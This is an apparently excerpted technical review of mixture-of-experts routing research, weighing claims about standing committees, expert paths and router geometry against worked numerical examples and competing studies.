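Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, make a claim about groups: a small "standing committee" of experts does most of the work in every subject. They used MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and sorted its 57 subjects into nine domains such as physics, humanities, and business and law. At each layer, they find the committee as follows:

1. Record the router's weights at the last token of each question, and average each expert's weight over the questions in a domain.
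2. Rank the experts in each domain, and keep those that reach the top $k$ in more than 80% of domains, which means at least eight of the nine.
3. For each remaining expert, compute its average rank across domains and the variance of that rank. The committee consists of the experts that no other candidate beats on both measures.

Suppose expert A has an average rank of 1.2 and a variance of 0.3, B has 2.5 and 0.1, and C has 4.0 and 0.9. A and B form the committee because A ranks higher on average and B's rank varies less. C is left out because A has both a better average rank and a lower variance.

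The committees had one to five members and received up to 70.5% of the routing weight in a layer. They are small partly because of how they are defined. An expert that ranks first in every domain has the best possible rank and no variance, so it eliminates all other experts from the committee. This happened in OLMoE's first layer. Of the 90 layers that Wang and colleagues list across three models, 21 have a committee of one.

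More importantly, the procedure averages each expert's weight separately, so it could put two experts in the committee even if they never ran for the same token.

### What the overlap and concentration scores measure

Wang and colleagues support their claim with two standard measures. One is Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of members two sets share by the number of distinct members across the two sets. If the top experts for medicine are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and those for law are 1, 2, 3 and 5, the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. Scores range from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets.

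The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the experts share the routing weight. With average weights $c_1, \dots, c_N$ it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |c_i - c_j|}{2N \sum_i c_i}$$

If four experts each receive a quarter of the weight, $G$ is 0. If two of them receive half each and the others receive nothing, $G$ is 0.5. $G$ is $1 - k/N$ whenever the same $k$ of $N$ experts share all the weight equally. The last column of the table gives that value for each model.

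| Model | Jaccard, overall | Jaccard, lowest | Gini, overall | Gini if the same $k$ experts shared equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0.874 | 0.796 | 0.896 | 0.875 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.867 | 0.710 | 0.921 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.867 | 0.530 | 0.947 | 0.938 |

For OLMoE, two domains that share seven of their top eight experts have a similarity of 0.78. The average similarity is 0.87, so a typical pair of domains differs by at most one expert.

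Uneven use alone could produce both scores if the most-used experts were the same in every domain. A router could give each expert its own fixed chance of running, regardless of the subject and of which other experts ran. A few experts would then dominate the averages everywhere, so Jaccard and Gini would both be high even though the experts were selected independently. The scores are evidence against each subject having its own experts, at least at the token that Wang and colleagues measured, but they are not evidence that the most-used experts work as a group.

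The choice of token may explain much of the concentration. The observed Gini values are only slightly above those in the last column, and Wang and colleagues report that in some layers the share of experts in use was close to $k/N$, so nearly the same $k$ experts must have run for every question in those layers. This would be expected if all the prompts ended with the same word or punctuation mark, since routing depends heavily on the token. But when Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, ran OLMoE on ordinary text (web pages, code, scientific articles and chat), all 64 experts in each of three layers processed at least 2,048 tokens.

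Wang and colleagues also looked for committees in DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages, sorted into four groups. They again found committees of one to four experts, but mostly different ones. Only one of the 14 layers they list has exactly the same committee as on MMLU, and six share no members with it. So the committees are stable across school subjects but not across kinds of text. They also depend on $k$. When Wang and colleagues cut the number of selected experts in OLMoE from 8 to 6, only 39% of the original committee members remained, though such a change disturbs the whole model.

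### Removing the committee

In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Wang and colleagues suppressed one layer's committee at a time and rescaled the remaining weights. The share of correct MMLU answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 19%, depending on the layer, and the share of questions the model left unanswered rose from 3% to at least 33%. Suppressing the committees in later layers did the most damage.

Such large losses suggest that the model relied on these experts, but not necessarily as a group. The committee in layer 21 is a single expert, and removing it left only 5% of answers correct. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the committee with random experts or with others that run equally often. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether committee membership matters beyond each member's large weight. With the committee of layer 26 removed, about 5% of the answers given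 were right, well below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four options. The intervention may therefore have disrupted the form of the model's output as well as its knowledge.

Wang and colleagues suggest that committee experts handle grammar and the framing of a question, while the other experts supply specialised knowledge. Words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" went to the same committee members across subjects. However, the researchers counted a word only if it repeatedly activated an expert in at least three domains. Common words pass that test easily, but a chemical symbol that appears mainly in chemistry questions can hardly pass it.

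Experts that run together may still have a role as a group. *Specialization through Collaboration* (2026) concludes that specialisation emerges from experts activating together across all layers. Testing this requires data on which experts run for the same token, and committee membership doesn't provide it.

### Coherent overlap

Tian and colleagues ask what a token gains from being sent to several experts. An intuitive answer is that the experts divide the hidden state between them, each handling directions that the others miss. To test this, the researchers represent each expert by the 128 main directions in the hidden states that the router sends to it.

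Across six models (OLMoE, Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE-16B, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Gemma4-26B-A4B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B), the experts overlapped heavily. The distance between two experts' sets of directions was about the same as the variation within a single expert's inputs. But the experts were not interchangeable. When Tian and colleagues replaced the selected set with other experts that were about as busy, the replacements left 1.01 to 1.90 times as much of the hidden state unexplained in each of the 18 layers examined.

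A set of experts can fit a token well because each expert suits it or because the experts complement each other. Tian and colleagues separate these possibilities with a factorial design that independently varies the expert under test and the higher-ranked experts that come before it. The expert under test is either one that the router selected or its rival, the highest-scoring expert outside the set. The earlier experts are either the actual ones or substitutes. For each combination, the researchers measure the fraction of the still unexplained part of the hidden state that the expert under test covers. The numbers below are invented to show the calculation.

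| | With the actual earlier experts | With substitute earlier experts |
|---|---|---|
| Selected expert | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Rival | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Advantage of the selected expert | 0.03 | 0.08 |

In this example, the selected expert beats its rival in both columns, so it is a good choice in its own right. But it isn't especially suited to its actual companions, because its advantage is 0.03 in the first column, compared with 0.08 in the second. The interaction is therefore −0.05.

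Tian and colleagues found this pattern in OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE-16B. The selected expert beat its rival on average in all 39 combinations of layer and rank, and the interaction was negative in all 39. This is probably because the router scores every expert from the same hidden state, so the experts it selects tend to match the same directions, and the higher-ranked ones have already covered much of what the next one could add. A simpler comparison is misleading. When Tian and colleagues replaced the earlier experts and the expert under test together, all 39 later experts looked worse than their replacements.

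These measurements concern the experts' inputs, and experts with similar inputs can still produce different outputs. Tian and colleagues therefore also measured next-token prediction while adding the selected experts one at a time. The added expert improved prediction in 24 of 39 cases, and the other 15 were inconclusive. It helped in 17 of 21 cases in OLMoE and all three in Mixtral, but in only 4 of 15 in DeepSeek-MoE-16B. The DeepSeek result fits the finding in *MoE Lens* that the top-weighted expert of a similar model does nearly as well alone. Lower-ranked experts also helped less. In layer 16 of OLMoE, adding the second expert lowered the loss by 0.091, while adding the eighth lowered it by only 0.003.

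Small gains can still add up. Replacing the seven lower-ranked experts in that layer did more damage than replacing the top one, although the top expert mattered more in seven of the nine layers tested across the three models. Tian and colleagues call this pattern coherent overlap, meaning that the router picks experts that suit the token from a shared region of the hidden state, and several of them can be useful without each covering its own part. The evidence on usefulness comes from three models, and the evidence on overlap comes from six.

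### What a label for one expert leaves out

A label can pass its test and still cover only one of an expert's roles. Suppose the expert with the mixed description in gpt-oss-20b responded most strongly to words for injuries. A test built from its strongest responses would confirm the label "injury words", although the expert also runs on diodes and brand names. Something like this may explain why scores differ so much between studies. Herbst and colleagues found F1 scores above 0.8 for most experts, using passages with the strongest responses. Lasy and colleagues applied the same labelling method to OLMoE but tested it on tokens that the router sent to each expert. Their average score was 0.305, and 19% of the descriptions scored zero because they were too narrow. The two scores are not directly comparable, since Lasy and colleagues used a stricter scorer and a smaller share of positive examples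 (15% instead of half). Marking every example as positive would score 0.67 on Herbst and colleagues' test and 0.26 on Lasy and colleagues' test.

A layer's output depends on which experts run together, so even a complete list of one expert's roles would not be enough to predict it. Suppose expert A adds (1, 0) to the hidden state, B adds (0, 1) and C adds (−1, 0), all after weighting. When A runs with B, the layer adds (1, 1). When A runs with C, their outputs cancel and the layer adds nothing. The label "A pushes in the first direction" is accurate in both cases, but predicting the layer's effect also requires knowing which other expert ran. Lasy and colleagues themselves suggest that expert sets, or paths across layers, may be easier to interpret than single experts, because there are many more of them and each could have a narrower meaning.

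## The view that meaning lies in expert paths across layers

Lasy and colleagues only suggest that paths might have narrower meanings than single experts. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) make this the main claim of *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*. They agree that a typical expert is polysemantic, but argue that the sequence of experts a token visits over several layers corresponds to a single kind of meaning, which makes the path the natural unit of interpretation.

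They start by splitting the hidden state into a part that the router can read and a part that it can't, and apply this split to six models: Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-20b, OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, GLM-4.5-Air and Granite-4-Tiny.

### What a router can read

If the router's weight vectors $w_i$ are the rows of a matrix $W$, the scores for a hidden state $u$ are $r = Wu$. The row space of $W$ contains every vector that is a sum of multiples of those rows. Any hidden state splits in exactly one way into a vector inside the row space and a vector perpendicular to it:

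$$u = u_{\text{read}} + u_{\text{unread}}, \qquad W u_{\text{unread}} = 0, \qquad W u = W u_{\text{read}}$$

The unreadable part is perpendicular to every $w_i$, so it adds zero to every score. To compute the split, Ye and colleagues use the singular value decomposition of $W$, which gives a matrix $V$ whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the row space. The readable part is $u_{\text{read}} = VV^\top u$, and computing it requires no training or tuning.

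For example, suppose a layer has two experts with weight vectors (1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0), and the hidden state is $u = (5, 1, 10)$. The row space is the line through (1, 1, 0), so $V$ has one column, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, and

$$u_{\text{read}} = (v \cdot u)\,v = (3, 3, 0), \qquad u_{\text{unread}} = (2, -2, 10)$$

The full hidden state gives scores of 6 and −6, and so does its readable part, (3, 3, 0), on its own. Replacing the unreadable part with (−7, 7, 0) would not change the router's choice, but it would change what the layer does, because the selected expert takes the whole hidden state as input. Ye and colleagues therefore call the readable part a control signal and the unreadable part content.

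The readable part is small because $N$ weight vectors span at most $N$ dimensions, which is 64 of 2,048 in OLMoE and 32 of 2,880 in gpt-oss-20b. Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, point out that only differences between scores affect the choice, which reduces the maximum to $N - 1$. If the weight vectors in the example were (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1), the third number in the hidden state would raise both scores by 10. Ye and colleagues' split would count it as readable even though it could not change which expert is chosen. Labzin and colleagues remove such directions by subtracting the average weight vector from each weight vector.

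Routers also seem to rely on a few dimensions in which the hidden state is large. Ye and colleagues trained probes (simple classifiers) to predict the top-scoring expert from the largest 2% of dimensions, which is about 40 in OLMoE. The probes were right about half the time in OLMoE and 30 to 80% of the time across all six models, compared with at most 6% when they used a random 2% of dimensions. The probes were wrong too often to establish Ye and colleagues' claim that the large dimensions are causally sufficient to drive routing.

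### Predicting the next layer's expert

The readable part predicted the current layer's top expert with about 99% accuracy, but this is little more than a check on the method, because the readable part determines the scores exactly. For the next layer's top expert, its accuracy was only about 35%, compared with about 65 to 75% for the unreadable part.

Ye and colleagues interpret this as a hand-off. The router uses the control signal to select experts. Those experts also process the content that the router could not read, and they write some of the result in directions that the next router can read, so it becomes part of the next control signal. If this is correct, an expert also helps determine where the token goes next, and a description of the expert in isolation would miss that.

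However, the same probe results could occur even if the experts converted nothing. Suppose the next layer's router in the example has weight vectors (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), and the hidden state arrives unchanged. This router reads (2, −2, 0), which was in the unreadable part one layer earlier. Because the two routers read different directions, the next choice can be predicted entirely from the earlier unreadable part and not at all from the earlier readable part. Large models have plenty of dimensions for this to happen. If OLMoE's routers read random directions, about 97% of what one router reads would lie in the previous router's unreadable part.

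The same problem affects a second piece of evidence. Ye and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each part in one layer and the same part in the next. It settled at 0.75 to 0.90 for the unreadable part and was much lower for the readable part, so they describe the control signal as rotating from layer to layer while the content persists. In the example, the similarity is zero between the two readable parts, (3, 3, 0) and (2, −2, 0), and 0.89 between the two unreadable parts, (2, −2, 10) and (3, 3, 10). The example therefore reproduces the reported pattern even though the hidden state is the same in both layers.

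Work on faster inference suggests that much of the next layer's routing signal often exists in advance. When a model is too large for the GPU's memory, engineers try to predict which experts the next layer will need and load them early. According to *Prefetch-Steered Routing* (2026), applying a layer's router to the hidden state that enters the previous layer's experts predicts the selection well, because the hidden state changes little between layers. *Who Should Own the Expert Cache?* (2026) reports that a predictor using the next layer's router weights found 64.7% of the selected experts on average, but the figure ranged from 1% to 84% depending on the layer. Where prediction fails, the previous layer's experts may have changed the signal, as the hand-off account requires, but the change may instead come from attention, which runs between those experts and the next layer's router.

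The rotation may also partly reflect differences in the coordinates each layer uses. When Labzin and colleagues aligned the readable parts of different layers, a single linear rule explained 39 to 71% of the variation in the next layer's readable part, up from 3 to 22% before alignment.

### Where language, token identity and position are stored

Ye and colleagues then measured how much information each part carries about the language of the text, the identity of the token and its position in the sequence. In all six models, the unreadable part carried more information about all three, and the difference was largest in the middle layers. They conclude that the control signal represents the more abstract function a token serves, while surface features are carried in the content, which the router does not read.

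This comparison favours the unreadable part, which has about 30 times as many dimensions as the readable part in OLMoE and about 90 times as many in gpt-oss-20b, because a larger vector can hold more information about almost anything. The test for token identity also covered only the 100 most common tokens.

Other researchers find that token identity strongly influences routing. Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B write hundreds of versions of a C sorting function and compared expert sets at matching places in different versions. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity for programs that compiled to different machine instructions. Random sets would score 0.016.

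| Layer | Same token | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.709 | 0.101 |
| 8 | 0.495 | 0.190 |
| 14 | 0.485 | 0.223 |
| 20 | 0.437 | 0.194 |
| 38 | 0.401 | 0.118 |

Token identity matters less in the middle layers than at the start, as Ye and colleagues' account would predict. But even at layer 14, the sets of experts for the same token overlapped more than twice as much as those for different tokens. This result comes from one model on one programming task, but *Semantic Parallelism* (2025) similarly reports that DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, two of Ye and colleagues' six models, kept sending a given token to a narrow set of experts across many contexts.

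These findings are consistent with the probes, which show only that the readable part carries less information about the token. A small amount at each layer can add up over a path. Hayashi and colleagues cite an experiment by Nuriyev and Kulp that recovered the input token from expert selections alone 91.2% of the time. If the selections identify the token that well, a full path must represent more than the token's abstract function.

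### How coarse choices combine

The argument moves from control signals to paths because a single routing decision carries little information. Choosing the top expert out of 32 conveys at most 5 bits, and choosing a set of 4 conveys at most about 15. Ye and colleagues argue that because each decision is so coarse, specialisation has to build up over several layers.

A toy model with two experts in each of three layers shows how this could work. In layer 1, expert A receives symbols and expert B receives words. In layer 2, A receives code and B receives prose. In layer 3, A receives tokens that follow a number and B receives everything else.

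| Token | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon in "count: int" | A | A | B |
| Colon in "as follows:" | A | B | B |
| Colon in "at 09:30" | A | B | A |
| "int" in "count: int" | B | A | B |
| "miles" in "20 miles" | B | B | A |

Every expert in this example handles a mixture of tokens. Expert A in layer 3 receives both the colon in a time and the word "miles", and expert B in layer 2 receives most of English prose. But all five paths are different, and a path can have a fairly narrow meaning. The path A–B–A, for example, corresponds to a symbol that follows a number in prose. Three layers that each split tokens two ways produce eight groups, and each further layer can double that number.

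Ye and colleagues use the colon as an example. They had several language models generate text in which a colon marked a variable's type in code, introduced a list or explanation, or separated hours from minutes. They then plotted the colons' paths for each role, keeping the experts in the same arrangement so that the plots were comparable. The paths differed by role even though the token was identical.

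Routing clearly depends on context, but it is less clear that it depends on the colon's function. Colons in type annotations occur in code, and colons in times follow digits, so the routers could be responding to the kind of text or the preceding token. A stricter test would hold both fixed and change only the colon's function. A separate test, steering a colon onto another path, would show whether the path affects the output.

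*Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) provides independent evidence from pairs of sentences that contain the same ordinary word, used in either the same sense or different senses. In every model tested, the word's two occurrences shared fewer experts when the senses differed, and this effect was larger in the intermediate layers. The surrounding text also varies in these pairs, but the pairs are less tied to a particular format than the colons are.

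Ye and colleagues also looked for groups without choosing a token in advance. In gpt-oss-20b, they collected tokens that shared a path through layers 8 to 16. These tokens tended to serve the same semantic function, even when they came from different languages or were written differently. This is the strongest evidence for the path view, since neither a shared token nor a shared language would explain it.

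### Whether long paths are coherent only because they are specific

Groups of tokens can be coherent just because they are small. If every group contained one token, all of them would be perfectly coherent, but the grouping would explain nothing. If only the top expert in each layer is recorded, there are $32^9$ possible paths through layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b, or about 35 trillion, far more than the 10 million tokens used in Ye and colleagues' path analysis.

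In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) recorded the top expert for each token at each of 24 layers in a model with 16 experts per layer. The 7.18 million tokens followed 6.26 million different paths, so at least 85% of those paths had only one token each. Gu and colleagues emphasise that tokens use a tiny fraction of the roughly $10^{29}$ possible paths, which is unavoidable with only 7 million tokens. Some common paths had recognisable themes, including punctuation, people's names and verbs of speech, which shows that paths can be meaningful but does not establish that most are.

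Expert paths would probably produce coherent groups of tokens whatever the routers had learned. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) shows that tokens with similar hidden states get similar router scores. Tokens that share a top expert nine times in a row are therefore likely to have had similar hidden states throughout, and such tokens often have related meanings. Even routers with random weights would tend to group tokens with similar hidden states. The path is a privileged unit only if its groups are more coherent than equally small groups formed in another way.

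Ye and colleagues' comparison of clusters is a partial version of this test. When they clustered tokens by the readable part of the hidden state, each cluster contained an average of 4.3 different tokens. When they clustered without isolating the readable part, the averages were only 1.1 and 1.4. Those clusters mostly repeated a single token, so their coherence was trivial. Ye and colleagues also judged the clusters in the readable part to be substantially more monosemantic than those in the full hidden state.

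If specificity alone explained the result, clusters from the full hidden state should have done just as well. They did not, so the choice of directions seems to matter. But the comparison has three gaps:

- Projecting 2,880 dimensions onto 32 discards most of the information in the hidden state, including much of what distinguishes one token from another. Clusters in a random 32-dimensional projection might also mix tokens. Labzin and colleagues use random projections of equal size as a control in their own experiments, and the same control would be useful here.
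- The number of different tokens doesn't show that they are related in meaning. "The", "the" and "THE" can count as three tokens, while three unrelated words would give the same count.
- The clusters come from the readable part of the hidden state, not from the paths. They could be meaningful even if the path were only a rough record of them, in which case the readable part would be the better unit.

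The last of these is the most serious for the path view. A path records only which experts had the highest scores, but the readable part also includes how large those scores were and how close the other experts' scores were to them.

A model may also need far fewer distinct paths than it uses. Gu and colleagues trained a variant whose neighbouring layers share router weights. They identified the most common paths early in training and restricted the model to those paths for the rest of training. With 500 paths, the average score on eight benchmarks was 48.9%, compared with 48.7% for unrestricted routing. With 10 paths, it fell to 46.2%. This suggests that most of the differences among millions of paths are not essential for this kind of performance. However, the experts could adapt to the restriction during training, so the result doesn't show that an existing model could do without its rarer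 paths.

### What recording only the top expert loses

Gu and colleagues record only the top expert because this gives each token one well-defined path. Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, measured how much part-of-speech information this loses. They trained a classifier to predict a token's part of speech from its path through each of six models, once using all the selected experts and once using only the top expert at each layer. Accuracy ranged from 75 to 89% with all the selected experts and fell by at most 3 percentage points with only the top one.

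So the top expert alone keeps most of the grammatical information in a path. But the test used only 15 categories, and a distinction as fine as the three uses of a colon might depend more on the other experts. The paths may also have worked partly by identifying the token itself. Guessing each word's most common part of speech was right 91% of the time, more often than predictions from any of the paths.

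Recording only the top expert can also make two tokens' paths differ when the model's computation barely does. Suppose two tokens both use experts 3 and 7, with gate weights of 0.31 and 0.30 for the first token and 0.30 and 0.31 for the second. The layer processes them almost identically, but their recorded paths differ. These differences add up across layers. If two tokens had a 90% chance of sharing the top expert at each layer, independently of the other layers, they would share a complete nine-layer path only 39% of the time.

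The opposite error is also possible. In gpt-oss-20b, two tokens could have the same recorded path while sharing only one of their four experts at every layer. Requiring all four to match would avoid this but make shared paths much rarer. Measuring the overlap between expert sets at each layer, as Hayashi and colleagues do, would reduce both errors, though tokens would then be more or less similar instead of belonging to distinct paths.

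## The view that routing mirrors the geometry of hidden states

A router's only input is the token's hidden state, so experts, sets of experts and paths across layers may have no meaning that the hidden state doesn't already have. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that experts appear to specialise because the model places different kinds of text in different regions of its hidden-state space, and the router only divides up that space. If they are right, explaining why an expert handles certain tokens requires understanding how the model arranges its hidden states, which is an unsolved problem in dense models too.

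### Why similar hidden states get similar scores

The router's scores are a linear function of the hidden state, $r = Wu$. If two tokens have hidden states $u_a$ and $u_b$, their scores differ by $W(u_a - u_b)$, so

$$\lVert W u_a - W u_b \rVert \le \lVert W \rVert \, \lVert u_a - u_b \rVert$$

where $\lVert W \rVert$ is the largest factor by which the router matrix can lengthen any vector. Hidden states that are close together must therefore get scores that are close together.

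The four-expert example from the start of the report had weight vectors (2, 0), (−1, 1), (0.5, 0) and (1, −1), which makes $\lVert W \rVert$ about 2.65. The hidden state (1, 2) gives scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and the nearby hidden state (1.1, 1.9) gives 2.2, 0.8, 0.55 and −0.8. The two hidden states are 0.14 apart, so their scores can be at most 0.38 apart, and they are 0.35 apart. Experts 1 and 2 run for both tokens.

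Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick refine this bound because hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. They collect the hidden states of many tokens, find the main directions, and write $\Pi$ for the projection onto them. Splitting the difference between two tokens into a part inside those directions and a remainder gives

$$\lVert W u_a - W u_b \rVert \le \lVert W \Pi \rVert \, \lVert \Pi (u_a - u_b) \rVert + \lVert W (I - \Pi)(u_a - u_b) \rVert$$

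The last term is small if nearly all the variation lies in the main directions. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, it was negligible with 1,200 directions. But the actual score differences were far below both bounds, and the refined bound was not much tighter than the simple one.

Both bounds apply to scores, but top-$k$ selection can turn a tiny difference in scores into a different expert set. In the example, the hidden state (1, 1.51) gives expert 2 a score of 0.51 and expert 3 a score of 0.5, so expert 2 runs. With (1, 1.49), expert 2 scores 0.49 and expert 3 runs instead. A token keeps its expert set if every score changes by less than half the gap between the scores of the last expert selected and the first one left out. Lower-ranked experts often seem to be near this boundary. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick removed all but 1,200 of 2,048 directions from the hidden states of 50,000 mathematical tokens,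 the top expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for over 40% of tokens. Some of those changes may only reorder experts within the same set.

The converse is false, because very different hidden states can get the same experts. The hidden state (10, 20) is far from (1, 2), but its scores are all ten times as large, so experts 1 and 2 run again. The abstract of *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* calls similar hidden states both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use, but the paper's data only support "sufficient". The researchers compared all pairs of tokens from 16 sequences of web text at the middle layer of five models. Pairs with similar hidden states had similar scores, but pairs with different hidden states could have similar or different scores.

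They also found that whole passages with more similar average hidden states used more similar experts, in a test on 100 sequences of web text and 100 of mathematics. Pairs of one web passage and one mathematics passage had less similar hidden states, which would explain why Muennighoff and colleagues saw experts specialise by domain in OLMoE.

The bound holds for any linear router, so none of this depends on what the router has learned. In a follow-up, *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick study untrained routers with random weights. These routers spread tokens across experts when the hidden states are diverse and send them to the same experts when the hidden states become alike. But a trained router's weights still determine which differences between hidden states affect routing. Given the same hidden states, one router could sort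 tokens by language and another by topic.

### What load balancing adds

The hidden states in a layer often share a large common component. If that component favours one expert, every token goes to that expert, and a balancing loss penalises this imbalance. Suppose two tokens have hidden states (10, 1) and (10, −1), and two experts have weight vectors (1, 1) and (0, −1). The first token gives scores of 11 and −1, and the second gives 9 and 1, so both go to expert 1. If training changes the second weight vector to (1, −1), the first token gives 11 and 9, and the second gives 9 and 11. The tokens now go to different experts, because the common component adds 10 to both scores and no longer affects the choice.

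Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove a more general version. They write each hidden state as $u_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is common to all tokens and the $\xi_i$ average to zero. If a router nearly minimises a simplified balancing loss, then $w \cdot \mu$ must be almost the same for every expert. The proof assumes small scores and leaves out the main training objective, so they expect real routers to only partly suppress the common direction.

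Their evidence for this effect is suggestive. In gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing loss, the hidden states of different tokens became more alike with depth. But after layer 11 the router's outputs did not become more alike, and the router responded only weakly to the direction the hidden states shared. Trinity-Mini and Moonlight, which were trained without the usual loss, did not show this pattern. They were also trained with a different optimiser, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

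*Demons in the Detail* found that experts specialise less when the load has to be even within small batches, and the proof may also explain why. If a small batch contains only computer code, whatever makes a hidden state look like code is part of $\mu$, and the loss trains the router to ignore it. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer this as a possible explanation but did not train models to test it.

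*Beyond Magnitude* (Xiros, Damianos and colleagues, 2026) describes a router designed to discount the common component. It scores an expert by how much better the expert matches the token than it matches a running average of the layer's hidden states. With this router, the experts' boundaries followed linguistic structure more closely than under ordinary top-$k$ routing, and average accuracy on nine reasoning benchmarks rose by 0.67 to 1.77 percentage points. This is some evidence against the claim that specialisation is not a property of the routing architecture, since changing the router changed how the experts specialised.

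### Why routers and experts come to align

The geometric argument explains which tokens go to the same expert, but not why that expert should be suited to them. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, find a reason in how training updates the weights. The router takes the dot product of $u$ with its weight vector $w_i$, and each input neuron of the expert takes the dot product of $u$ with a weight vector $v$ of its own. When a token goes to expert $i$, the gradients of the loss $L$ are

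$$\nabla_{w_i} L = \gamma \, u, \qquad \nabla_{v} L = \delta \, u$$

where $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are single numbers. Both vectors therefore accumulate multiples of the same hidden states, those of the tokens that the expert has processed. This is exact only if the softmax covers just the selected experts. In OLMoE, which applies it to all of them, the prediction error also changes the router vectors of experts that didn't run.

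A shared history makes alignment likely but not certain, because $\gamma$ and $\delta$ can differ in size and sign from token to token. Ahrac and colleagues add that AdamW, the optimiser they used, rescales each coordinate separately, which changes the direction of the updates.

To look for alignment in trained models, they ran 1,000 Wikipedia titles through OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In all three models, the selected experts with higher router scores also had stronger responses from their input neurons. Differences between selected and unselected experts were less consistent. Each expert has two sets of input neurons. In OLMoE, both sets responded more strongly in the selected experts at every layer. In each of the other two models, only one set showed a clear difference on average.

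Ahrac and colleagues also tested whether experts use the direction that the router reads. They removed that direction from the selected experts' inputs in OLMoE, one layer at a time, while keeping the selection and gate weights fixed. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing the median of 32 control directions did. But in all but one layer, removing at least one of the control directions raised the loss more than removing the router's direction.

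In a further experiment, Ahrac and colleagues replaced the learned router. Each expert kept a running average of the hidden states sent to it, and each token went to the experts whose averages had the highest cosine similarity to its own hidden state, with a bias to keep the load even. A model with 1 billion parameters trained this way had a perplexity of 15.40 on its training data, compared with 15.01 for the model with the best learned router. The extra loss was greatest for rare tokens and larger than average for tokens near the boundary between experts. They conclude that much of what a router learns is a summary of the tokens it has sent to each expert.

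The small gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because experts can adapt during training to whatever router they have. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (Olson et al.) cites earlier studies in which random routing performed about as well as top-$k$ routing. A random router would therefore be a useful control.

The experiments also compared models that balance load differently. In a model trained with a balancing loss and a penalty on large scores, the average cosine similarity between a layer's router vectors was 0.57 to 0.63, compared with 0.13 to 0.32 in a model that balanced its load with biases. Ahrac and colleagues explain that the loss makes every token change every router vector, and conclude that this erodes specialisation. But similar router vectors can still separate tokens well. In the two-expert example, changing the weight vectors from (1, 1) and (1,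 −1) to (2, 1) and (2, −1) raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.6. This change adds the same amount to both scores, so the same expert still wins for every token.

### Whether people can describe the patterns

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick report several results that suggest routing does not follow categories that people use. It would follow them, and be easy to describe, if hidden states were arranged by those categories.

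One study took solutions that 60 language models had written to 30 problems from a mathematics competition and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, it found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the routing at a layer, then measured the Jaccard similarity between sets. The similarity was about 60% for solutions to the same problem by different writing models, no higher than for solutions to different problems by the same writing model. It was much higher for two solutions to the same problem by the same writing model. Each comparison was made within a single reading model, because expert numbers don't correspond across models.

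The result suggests that a writer's habits affect routing about as much as the problem does. But the study doesn't report the overlap when both the writer and the problem differ, so it is unclear how much either one contributes. All the texts are also competition mathematics, so their subjects differ little. And people may well be able to describe a writer's habits, such as notation or wordiness.

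Counting experts over a whole solution can also hide information that is present at single tokens. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) compares the experts a Qwen model used across ten competition problems when producing the same token, the marker that ends its answer. The routing patterns grouped by problem, with less than 5% mixing between problems.

For their second test, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave three pairs of prompts to Ling-mini, another mixture-of-experts model. One pair asked for different concepts in the same style, one for the same concept in plain and mathematical language, and one for solutions in different languages. They used cosine similarity to compare how often each expert ran for the two texts in a pair. The similarity was close to 1 for all three pairs while the model processed the prompts. As the model generated its answers, the similarity stayed high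 for some pairs and dropped sharply for others. Routing on the prompt is therefore a poor guide to routing during the answer. The later differences can still be predictable from the text of the prompts, since requests for solutions in different languages should produce different answers.

In the deep layers of gpt-oss-20b, the model used almost the same experts to read a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test for language models, as it did to read an encyclopedia passage about the history of Wimbledon. To test how general this was, researchers removed all but 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers, keeping those used most on a single handwritten paragraph. This raised the loss on prompts about four different topics by less than 10%. The loss rose substantially on text that included an answer, so the removed experts were important once the model began to write.

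This pattern may be peculiar to gpt-oss. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect it arises because the model begins every answer with the same few tokens, so its late hidden states converge as it prepares to produce them. Removing the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds a user's message, reduced the effect, and a model from Baidu that does not produce such reasoning showed no comparable effect. If their explanation is right, the deep layers still route by hidden state, but that state represents the coming output more than the text the model has just read.

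### Routing that responds to meaning

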